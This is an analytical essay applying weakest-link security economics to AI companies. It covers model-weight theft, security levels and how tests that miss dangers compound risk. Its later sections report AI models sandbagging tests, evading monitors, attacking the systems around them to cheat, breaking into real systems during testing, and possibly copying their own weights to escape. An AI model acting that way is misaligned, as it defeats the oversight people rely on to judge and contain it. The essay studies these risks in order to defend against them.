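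Closing one gap may then send the agent to the next one. How often this happens must depend on how persistent the agent is and how well it can tell which safeguards are weak. The maximum rule is too pessimistic for a model that finds gaps only by accident, but about right for one that deliberately looks for them. A model that looks for gaps and can also remember what worked resembles Lohn's attackers who learn.

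### Waiting to see where the attack comes

A defender often doesn't know which link is weakest, and Böhme and Moore ask what he should do about it. Their model runs in rounds:

1. The defender has an asset and faces a number of possible attacks, each with its own countermeasure. He knows what the countermeasures cost, but has only a rough idea of how much each attack would cost the attacker.
2. He decides which countermeasures to buy.
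3. The attacker, who knows the true costs, finds the cheapest attack that still works and carries it out if it is profitable.
4. The defender has now learned where he was weak. He can buy that countermeasure before the next round, when the attacker looks for the next cheapest attack.

In the worked example, the asset is worth $1 million and earns 5% a round, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest of the 25 possible attacks has an expected cost to the attacker of $15,000, and each one after it costs $1,000 more in expectation. The uncertainty, σ, measures how far the true costs may differ from the expected ones.

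| σ | Defences bought with only one chance to buy | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, with later chances | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who knows all the costs buys the eleven defences that matter and never suffers an attack. If he is slightly unsure of the costs and has only one chance to buy, he adds a twelfth as insurance. If he is very unsure, he buys none, because any given defence is too likely to be the wrong one.

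When the defender can buy more defences later, he starts with fewer and adds others as attacks reveal which he needs. At σ = 1 he suffers more attacks, but his return on security spending rises from 31% to 53% because he wastes less on defences against attacks that would never have come. Böhme and Moore conclude that a firm which suffers a breach may have been following a sensible strategy. They add that their defender counts only his own losses, so a level of defence that is sensible for him may still be too low for everybody else.

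The strategy of waiting for an attack and then repairing what failed depends on surviving the attack. Each attack costs the defender 2.5% of his asset, or half a round's earnings. Suppose, more simply, that one of a company's five safeguards has a serious flaw, nobody knows which, and repairing any of them costs $10 million. The company can repair all five for $50 million, or it can wait for the attack, take the loss, and spend $10 million on the safeguard that failed. Waiting is cheaper if the loss is under $40 million. If the loss is $10 billion, waiting costs about two hundred times as much as repairing everything.

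Learning how an attack worked is also less useful when the loss cannot be undone. A bank that closes a loophole stops losing money through it, but an AI company that finds out how a thief copied its weights can protect only its next model, because the thief still has the stolen one. If the stolen model was dangerous, the company has in effect played a game with only one round. In Böhme and Moore's table, a very unsure defender gives up in a one-round game, but only because the loss is modest compared with the cost of buying every defence. With a catastrophe at stake, the defender would do better to protect everything, or not to create the asset until he knew more.

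A company can also find its weaknesses without suffering a loss, by paying people to attack it, studying failed attempts, and learning from thefts at other firms. These methods provide the information that the defender gets from the first few rounds of attacks in Böhme and Moore's model, though hired attackers reveal only the weaknesses they think of trying. A company might reasonably wait for a theft and then repair the weakness if its AI model is too weak to do much damage or will be out of date in a few months. But it is a mistake to keep doing so out of habit as the models become more dangerous.

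### When each party chooses its own effort

Böhme and Moore's defender controls all his defences. In Varian's model, separate parties each decide how much effort to put in. Party i values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is

P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P(F) is the probability that the system works. The party keeps adding effort until one more unit would raise P(F)vᵢ by less than cᵢ. How far it would go alone depends only on its ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ.

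Suppose, for example, that P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). A party working alone then stops adding effort when the chance of failure falls to cᵢ/vᵢ. Working alone, Anna, with a benefit-cost ratio of 20, would put in about 3.0 units of effort and leave a 5% chance of failure. Ben, with a ratio of 5, would put in about 1.6 units alone and leave a 20% chance.

Under the additive rule, Anna does all the work. Once she has put in her 3.0 units, another unit from Ben would be more effort than it was worth to him, so he does nothing and still gets a system that works 95% of the time. In this extreme form of free riding, the person who cares most does everything, even if someone else could do it more easily. The total is still too low because Anna ignores the benefit to Ben.

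Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest benefit-cost ratio, here Ben, sets the level of effort for everyone. Anna gains nothing by going above his 1.6 units, so she stops there too, and the system works 80% of the time. Both could also settle on less effort. If each expects the other to put in only one unit, neither has a reason to put in more, and the same is true of any common level down to zero. Varian expects the parties to settle on the highest of these levels, since they all prefer it.

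Varian finds that adding parties doesn't change the weakest-link level if they all have the same benefits and costs. If their costs differ, a newcomer with higher costs than everyone else would set the level. With the same P(F), if every party values the system at 1 and has a cost drawn at random between 0 and 1, one party alone gives an average reliability of 50%. Under the weakest-link rule, the average falls to 20% with four parties and 10% with nine. Under the additive rule, the party with the lowest cost does the work, so the average rises to 80% with four parties and 90% with nine.

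Anderson and Moore used this result to advise software firms to hire more testers but fewer and better programmers. They inferred this advice from Varian's model and offer no data from firms that tried it. The argument also assumes that the firm hires more or less at random. A firm that could reliably recognise careless programmers would lose much less by having a large team.

### Who should pay when the system fails?

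If Anna and Ben will not work hard enough by themselves, a court could make them pay for failures. Under the additive rule, Varian would charge the party who can prevent failure most cheaply for the other party's loss. That party then takes both parties' losses into account and makes the right amount of effort. The court can even give the money to the other party as compensation. A fully compensated party has no reason to prevent failure and so makes no effort, but under the additive rule only the first party needs to work.

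Strict liability, which makes a party pay whether or not it was careless, does not work under the weakest-link rule because Ben's idleness would ruin the system. Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and a party pays for the other's losses only if it fell short. If Anna meets the standard, Ben can escape liability only by meeting it too, and neither gains by exceeding it. With the numbers above, and each unit of effort costing 1, the best common level for the two together is about 2.5 units. A court that required this level would raise reliability from 80% to 92%.

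Either an AI company or the cloud provider that stores its weights could let a thief in. If the company always compensated the provider in full, the provider would have little reason to guard its own side. This is Varian's argument against strict liability, but it does not apply to most victims of an AI catastrophe, because they could have done nothing to prevent it. Relying on payment has a different problem in their case, since no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. A negligence rule is hard to apply because the court has to know how much care is enough, and nobody has good figures for AI.

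Security can suffer when the party responsible for it doesn't bear the losses from its failure. Anderson and Moore compare banks in the United States, which generally had to bear the cost of card fraud, with those in Britain, which usually got away with blaming the customer. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, because their staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously and became careless.

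### What happens in experiments and simulations

Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can leave the work to others, because any shortfall lowers the result for everyone, including the person responsible. Under the best-shot rule, one person's effort is enough, so the rest can relax. Free riding should therefore be rarest under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in a laboratory and included the additive rule as well. Participants behaved much as the theory predicts under all three rules when they contributed one after another, but only partly so when they all chose at once by sealed bid.

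That difference fits Varian's analysis. When parties move in turn under the weakest-link rule, the first can safely choose the highest level the other is willing to match, which leaves only one outcome. When they move at once, each has to guess what the other will do. *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) reports a later pilot experiment in which participants tried different choices and rarely converged on a fixed behaviour.

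It is harder to guess whether everyone will cooperate in a larger group. In a theoretical companion paper, *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags and colleagues let each player either protect the shared system or limit his own losses, for example by keeping backups. Players who doubt the others stop protecting the system and look after themselves, so even a rumour can end the cooperation. If each player has a 1% chance of dropping out, the chance that at least one does is about 10% in a group of ten and 63% in a group of a hundred. AI companies could similarly limit their own losses with insurance and contracts, but that would not protect the public.

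The most direct evidence for minimum standards comes from a simulation of ransomware, the crime of locking a victim's files and demanding payment. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates 5,000 firms, 50 criminal gangs and 200 insurers, with wealth, ransoms and recovery costs based on published figures. In every round, each gang picks 100 firms at random and attacks those it expects to profit from, if it can afford to. Beforehand, each firm invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever has the lowest expected loss. A firm that spends 1% of its resources a year on security, about the real average, has a 28% chance of stopping an attack.

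When firms could choose freely, they lost everything in all 100 runs. Most spent nothing on security in the early rounds, and the gangs grew rich by attacking them. Requiring every firm to invest at least 1% a round in security did not save them either. For about 700 rounds, the gangs took money from small and poorly defended firms, while the stronger firms used up their wealth on security and then fell too. With a 2% minimum, the average chance of stopping an attack passed 70% within about ten rounds. The attacks stopped because the gangs had not yet had time to grow and could no longer afford to attack. The firms kept a sizeable part of their wealth and spent less on security in total than under the 1% rule. Minimums above 2% also ended the attacks, but made the firms spend more than necessary.

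In the simulation, weak firms brought down strong ones although no rule required it, and Hastings and Sethumadhavan take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game. This is not strictly a weakest-link result, because the strong firms fell only once there were enough weak ones to fund the gangs' growth, and a single weak firm among 5,000 could hardly have done that. The result also depends on an assumption in the main runs that no firm earns anything, so wealth can only change hands or disappear. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let the firms' wealth grow by 1% or more a round, the firms outgrew their losses even though their security fell to nothing. The 2% figure is therefore not a recommendation for AI companies or anyone else, but the simulation is useful for showing that a minimum can be too low to work at all, and that a somewhat higher one can cost less overall.

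### Teams inside one company

A company's managers can set every team's budget, but they can't see how carefully each team works, and in that respect the teams resemble Varian's separate parties. The ratio that matters is what a team itself gains from safety compared with what it gives up for it. A product team whose bonuses depend on launch dates may have the lowest ratio in the company. If its work is a weakest link, its ratio determines how safe the company is, and rewarding the security team more will change nothing. Managers would have to increase what the product team gains from safety, reduce what it gives up, or set a standard it must meet, much like Varian's negligence rule.

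Searching for flaws is closer to additive, and the team that cares most about it may end up doing the other teams' share too. This is acceptable if that team is also good at searching. But if product engineers could find the same flaws in half the time, the company is paying too much to find them, and giving the most motivated team a bonus would make this worse.

Adding teams can lower the level of protection a company should aim for, even when managers control everything. In Varian's model each new party brings its own benefit from a working system, which helps offset the cost of its effort, but a company's loss from a catastrophe does not grow when it adds a department. Suppose again that P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), and that a working system is worth 20 times the cost of one team's unit of effort. If one team's work decides the outcome, the company should aim for 95% reliability. If four teams must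 all reach the same level, each unit of protection costs four times as much, and the company should aim for only 80%. This is a reason to arrange the work so that fewer teams can cause a disaster by themselves.

All of this extends the theory to teams inside an AI company, which neither Varian nor the laboratory experiments studied. Colleagues may behave differently from strangers in a laboratory because they talk to one another, they can report a careless team, and many of them may care about safety whatever their bonuses reward.

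### Rival companies

A thief's next move matters more between companies than within one. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags and colleagues analyse a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker hits only the player with the least protection. Each player therefore wants to be slightly better protected than the worst, and as soon as the worst player catches up, the others want to move ahead again. If the attack always succeeds, no set of fixed choices is stable. For almost all the values considered in the paper, the players spend more on protection than is best for the group.

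A thief who would accept any company's advanced model would put AI companies in this position. Each could protect itself by being a harder target than its least careful rival. For the public, whether the thief succeeds matters more than which company he robs, because he could use the stolen model against anyone. The theft is therefore a weakest-target problem for the companies but a weakest-link problem for everyone else. The game's finding that players overspend then no longer holds, because the game includes only losses to the player who is attacked. Its ideal solution, leaving one player almost undefended as a decoy, also fails unless the decoy is a computer with nothing dangerous on it.

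Blomquist and colleagues apply the same three rules to AI safety efforts worldwide. They treat basic safeguards and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone. They class developing shared standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, and a breakthrough such as a method for formally verifying a system's behaviour as best-shot, because everyone can use it once somebody has found it. The classification is sensible, but it rests on analogies with disease control and protecting the ozone layer, and they do not test it. It also leaves room for exceptions, since a careless company may matter little if its model is far less capable than the leaders'.

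Whether a company should announce its safety plans early depends on which rule applies. Under the weakest-link rule, the first mover in Varian's model can set a high level of effort, knowing that the other will match it. Under the additive rule, the first mover can do nothing and leave the work to its rival, and total effort is never higher than if both had moved at once. A public commitment to strong security should therefore encourage other companies to strengthen theirs when the weakest one decides the outcome, but a commitment to fund a large share of the world's safety research might lead others to fund less.

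In Varian's model, the laggard matches the leader only up to the level it would choose for itself, however much the leader does. Raising the laggard further requires changing what it gains or loses, through liability, conditions from customers or a legal minimum. Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation supports a legal minimum for thousands of firms facing criminals who live on ransoms. A state's hackers do not depend on stolen money, so weak companies would not fund attacks on strong ones in the same way. A weak company might still make those attacks easier if a thief could use its stolen model to find flaws in another company's defences.

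## Can other safeguards make up for poor security of model weights?

A customer who wants a model's help with a weapon has to get past the company's filters and monitoring, and staff can ban him for breaking the usage rules. If too many people like him get through, the board can withdraw the product. A thief with his own copy of the model faces none of these safeguards, so it hardly matters how many the company has or how good they are. Engineers call a single fault that disables several layers at once a common cause, and theft of the weights is one for every safeguard that runs on the company's servers.

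Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have identical weights and differ only in such safeguards, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document. Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have those of Mythos 5.

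To use a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only its architecture, which he might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. It also cites reported training costs, which the thief would avoid, of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

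Theft also makes loss of control more likely, as Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, argued in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Most plans for keeping a powerful model under control depend on a cautious developer. People who steal a model because they are desperate to catch up are unlikely to be cautious, so a company's work on oversight may be lost along with its filters.

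### What survives a theft

A stolen model keeps the tendency to refuse dangerous requests that it learned in training, but anyone who holds the weights can train it further. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. Newer models may resist this better, but the thief can try as often as he likes with nobody watching. This corresponds to Lohn's attacker who learns, with a detection rate of zero.

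Some of the models a thief might steal would not refuse harmful requests in the first place. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) lists several kinds that companies keep for internal use, including test versions without safeguards and models that researchers have trained to misbehave. These may be more dangerous to lose than the public product.

If the company left dangerous knowledge out of training, a thief should find it harder to restore that knowledge than to stop the model refusing to answer. The thief has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which a state's biologists could probably do but a small terrorist group might not be able to. Leaving knowledge out suits biology better than hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software faults already knows much of what an attacker needs.

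The need for computing power limits how much a thief can do with a stolen model more than whether he can use it. At RAND's 2024 price, $1 million would pay for about 200 billion tokens, far more than anyone planning a single attack could read. A thief who wanted to run a huge number of copies at once, for example to automate AI research, would need a data centre. A state may already have one, and the barrier falls as computing gets cheaper.

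Defences in wider society, such as repaired software, vaccines and laboratories that check who is ordering dangerous material, also survive the theft of model weights. Before it made Mythos 5's capabilities widely available, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. A thief cannot exploit flaws that such a project has already fixed. Defenders have much less time if they start after the theft. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Countermeasures against a biological threat take longer to scale up.

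A company can therefore partly make up for weak security by leaving out dangerous knowledge or by helping to build these outside defences. However, these measures also reduce the risk of misuse, so theft would remain the riskiest route in the earlier three-route example.

### Weak links inside security

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a company's model weights, in nine categories. They range from running hostile software and stealing passwords to breaking into buildings, compromising suppliers and bribing staff. Many of these would be enough on their own. RAND concludes that extra spending against one category "does not compensate for gaps in securing against another". An otherwise secure company could still have its weights stolen if somebody left a poorly protected copy on another system.

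Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one company faces an independent 1% chance of theft through each of the nine categories. Its total risk is about 8.6%. If a second company faces an independent 0.1% chance through each of eight categories and 10% through the ninth, its total risk is about 10.7%. The second company is less secure overall, even though it does better in eight of the nine categories.

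The weakest point may also be at another company. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers obtained designs for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost the United States more than $50 billion. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and the hackers broke into some of the less secure ones, then used that access to reach others. An AI company similarly depends on cloud providers, software suppliers and contractors.

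Along any one path of attack, a strong security layer can still make up for a weak one. RAND recommends two independent layers against criminal groups, four against most state operations and eight against the most determined states. Security therefore has the same structure as the company's whole fault tree, in which safeguards can compensate for weaknesses on their own path but do very little for weaknesses on other paths.

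In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic agrees that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". Its main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. That target fits the additive rule better than the weakest-link rule, because the unfinished items could include the most important one. It may be reasonable if several items protect the same path, but outsiders can't tell because Anthropic doesn't publish the full details.

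### How secure are the leading companies?

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | not specified |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | 4 |
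| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, so a company that has several measures from level 4 but lacks one from level 3 is still below level 3, much as under the weakest-link rule. The levels are rough guides, though. RAND based them partly on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought that the measures for level 3 would keep out any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible with the technology then available.

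Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. They have since made more promises about security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found measures to protect weights in 11 of 12 companies' safety policies. But these policies aim below the top level. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the companies' safety practices, found plans for only level 3 or 4, even for powerful future models. It judged OpenAI's standard too vague to check. Google DeepMind recommended security from about level 2 to about level 4, but stressed that these were only recommendations.

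In 2025, Anthropic described its measures as protecting weights against attackers without state backing. They included limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve certain actions. AI Lab Watch objected that the standard did not cover insiders who could request access to systems that handle the weights. There may be many such people, and an outside hacker could take over one of their accounts. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the industry go further, reaching RAND's level 4 and guarding against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

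The companies do not seem to be there yet. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places them broadly at level 3, with a few measures from level 4. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

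That objection has some force, because an outsider can easily miss a safeguard that a company keeps secret. But it bears mainly on whether Anthropic has reached level 3. Faisal notes that in its August risk report, the company treated sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no other leading developer could stop them either. Weight security is therefore probably the weakest link against a capable state, though against a criminal gang it may be no weaker than the companies' other defences.

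Stronger protection is becoming more practical. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within a year or two. By October it had tried out important parts of that work in prototype isolated environments, and it planned to run models there soon. It had put less effort into comparable physical security. Isolation alone would not bring the company to level 5, because a thief may be able to reach the weights by entering the building.

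### What the companies have told the public

The most systematic comparison covers eight voluntary commitments on AI safety that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point for each question that could be answered yes from its own public documents up to the end of 2024.

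The 16 companies averaged about 53% overall but only 17% on weight security, where 11 scored zero. The weight security commitment covered three questions: whether the company described its cybersecurity for weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points each, and only Anthropic showed that it had an insider-threat programme.

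These scores measure public disclosure rather than protection, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero, and it might have good reasons for secrecy. Some of the 16 companies largely do not develop their own models, so the commitment is a poor fit for them. Still, each of the three points went to at least one company, which suggests others could disclose more without helping thieves. The overall average is also a poor guide to security, because those three questions make up only a tenth of the total. Meta, for example, scored 67% overall but zero for weight security. Missing security data also limit what readers can learn from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

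### If a similar model will soon be free to download

Preventing theft matters less if anyone will soon be able to download an equally capable model. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reports that Anthropic found Mythos-class hacking abilities and weak safeguards in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. That was in September, about five months after Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos Preview. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* think China's use of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States.

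The value of security then depends on how long it delays unrestricted access to the model. Suppose that such access brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each month. If thieves steal the weights today and an open-weight equivalent would have appeared in six months, the theft adds about a 6% chance of catastrophe before then. If the equivalent would have taken two years, the added chance is about 21%. Even a short delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software or prepare medical countermeasures, because the model will be less dangerous when everyone has it.

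This objection is weakest for a company's unreleased models, which may be well ahead of anything available to download. It also assumes that the delay does not depend on security, but a thief could end the delay by publishing the stolen weights. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* gives this possibility as the reason current models need level 3, even though the likely thieves at that level are criminals rather than states.

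Rivals can also catch up without taking the weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. American security agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling leading US models, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at six and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

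Research ideas leak too. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consider them harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A company that protects only its weights may therefore lose its lead sooner than it expects. But a rival with only the ideas or the model's answers must still train its own model, while one with the weights can use the model immediately.

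### Harm from the company's own model

Perfect weight security would do little about misuse of the company's product or about a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes people who abused Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026 without needing to steal the weights. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude models also got into real systems during tests. Anthropic then added monitoring and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

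A company's models can run without filters even when nobody has taken the weights, as happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left the filters off for eleven months on platforms its contractors used. A few contractors also exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, which for about two weeks included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology.

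A company that already keeps out the thieves it is likely to face may do better to spend its next dollar on filters or monitoring. In 2024, RAND knew of only one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. This is only weak evidence that theft is rare, because state hackers often go undetected for years and, until recently, most companies had no model worth stealing in a major operation.

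The two kinds of protection also overlap, because some security spending reduces the risk of loss of control as well as theft. A model that copied its own weights to an outside computer would escape the company's safeguards just as a stolen model does, and limits on outgoing data could stop either. Anthropic plans to monitor its internal AI development for suspicious behaviour by both people and models.

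### Could better security make a race worse?

Being first to build a powerful model is worth more if nobody can steal it, so better security can give a company more reason to skip safety measures. Suppose a company values being first at 100 units, or at 20 if a rival gets a copy. Skipping a safety measure would raise its chance of being first by ten percentage points, but would also bring it an expected loss of 8 units. If the chance of theft is 50%, being first is worth 60 units on average, so skipping the measure gains the company 6 units, which is less than the expected loss. If theft is impossible, skipping it gains 10 units, and the company does better to take the risk.

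The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the argument holds only if several companies are close enough for a small gain in speed to matter, the winner expects to keep most of the benefit, and the company bears too little of the harm from an accident to be deterred. These conditions seem plausible for AI companies at least some of the time.

Once one company has a clear lead, security may instead give it more time for safety work. AI Lab Watch points out that if rivals can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer cannot put much effort into safety without falling behind. A developer with secure weights could use some of its lead to test the model and fix problems. Whether it would depends on its managers and how sure they are that no rival is about to catch up.

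Security also slows a company down. Ladish guessed that level 5 might cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and AI Lab Watch expects slower research to be a large part of the burden. It therefore advises even a safety-minded company not to adopt level 5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would pressure it to rush. The policies it reviewed from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allowed weaker safeguards if competitors did not adopt the same ones. An agreement to raise security everywhere would remove most of this disadvantage, but companies would still be tempted to race because the winner would have a model that nobody could steal.

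## What happens to the other safeguards when testing misses a danger?

Leading AI companies test a model for dangerous abilities, then use the results to decide how heavily to guard its weights and restrict its use. If the tests miss a danger, the company may never switch on the safeguards that would have stopped a thief or a malicious customer.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. The frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs more protection, such as being able to help somebody with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. METR, which evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it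 compared in December 2025. Nine policies gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each kind of danger. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. The company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

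Google sets alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April, also adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels for less severe risks. If Google finds that a model has reached none of the levels, it treats the model's risk as acceptable. If that finding is wrong, a dangerous model would be released with only the safeguards that Google applies regardless of the result.

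Anthropic has changed its framework the most. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, it could release a model with standard safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it had to apply a set of stronger safeguards. The 2026 policy, in version 3.4 since July, keeps the thresholds but has no fixed list of safeguards for future levels, because the company found such lists too rigid. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, though Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if its competitors don't. Such an argument still needs evidence of what the model can do, so the new policy also depends on testing, though less mechanically.

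### The limit that testing sets

Suppose that a model is dangerous, and that tests detect this with probability s. If they do, the company applies strong safeguards and the risk of catastrophe is q. If they don't, it applies only ordinary safeguards and the risk is r. The total risk is

R = s·q + (1 − s)·r

Suppose s is 0.8, q is 0.01 and r is 0.5. The total risk is then 0.008 + 0.1, or 0.108, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the one case in five where the tests miss the danger. Making the strong safeguards ten times better reduces the total only to about 0.101. Even making them perfect would reduce it only to 0.1, which the company could also achieve by raising the detection rate by about 1.6 percentage points. Raising the detection rate to 0.9 would reduce the total to 0.059.

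The formula can also show how much risk the company removes compared with never using the strong safeguards:

r − R = s × (r − q)

This is a product, so testing and safeguards can compensate for each other much as scores do in a geometric mean, and more than the weakest-link rule allows. In the example, however, the strong safeguards already remove 0.49 of a possible 0.5 when they are on, so improving them can increase the product by only another 2%, while better testing could increase it by 25%.

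A missed danger can also leave several layers weak at once, which makes testing a common cause of failure, as theft of the weights is. Suppose a route has two layers, and each fails 10% of the time if the company has strengthened it and 70% of the time if it hasn't. With a detection rate of 0.8, each layer fails 22% of the time on average. Both fail together 10.6% of the time, because a single wrong test result leaves both weak. Multiplying the two averages would give only about 5%.

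The company can also improve the ordinary safeguards that every model gets. Halving r to 0.25 lowers the total risk to 0.058, about as far as raising the detection rate to 0.9 does. Improving them could be easier than raising the detection rate, since a company can measure how well its ordinary filters work more readily than it can count the dangers its tests have missed.

### How far can the tests be trusted?

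Nobody knows the true detection rate, and it probably varies widely between dangers. The evidence from 2026 suggests several reasons it may be low.

Some outside evaluators said they had only days to study a model before release, where they used to have weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Harder tests are also expensive. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a tougher version of one cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said many of these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

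These are a few people's accounts and don't show how common the problem is. OpenAI has since begun giving some outsiders closer access. In November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring under protocols that provide for a secure on-site workspace. This should help with access, though OpenAI still decides whether to grant it.

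Some tests have become too easy. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on a test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Such contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than a missed danger. Even without contamination, a perfect score doesn't show whether a model has just passed a threshold or is far beyond it.

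The most worrying possibility is that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's current policy warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A model might hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, or behave well only while it seems to be under observation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in trials where the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do badly on purpose without being noticed. This is not evidence that Astra does so of its own accord. But if hiding an ability gets easier as models become more capable, the detection rate will be lowest for the models that most need strong safeguards.

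OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models faced very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better behaviour, which is probably part of the explanation. But the result is harder to interpret because it would mean less if Astra had recognised that it was being tested.

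### Safeguards that do not wait for a result

If a company keeps its strong safeguards on for every model, the risk is q whatever the tests find. In the example, it falls from 0.108 to 0.01. Anthropic has committed to something like this for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where its policy says it will maintain or improve its existing protections. Google applies some of its safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containing models in isolated environments from the research stage onwards.

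Applying strong safeguards to every model is burdensome. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, and it expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. A less burdensome rule is to apply strong safeguards unless tests rule out the danger. Suppose 80% of dangerous models test clearly positive, 15% give unclear results and 5% look harmless. A company that applies strong safeguards only after a clear positive has a risk of 0.108. If it also acts on unclear results, its effective detection rate is 0.95 and its risk is about 0.035.

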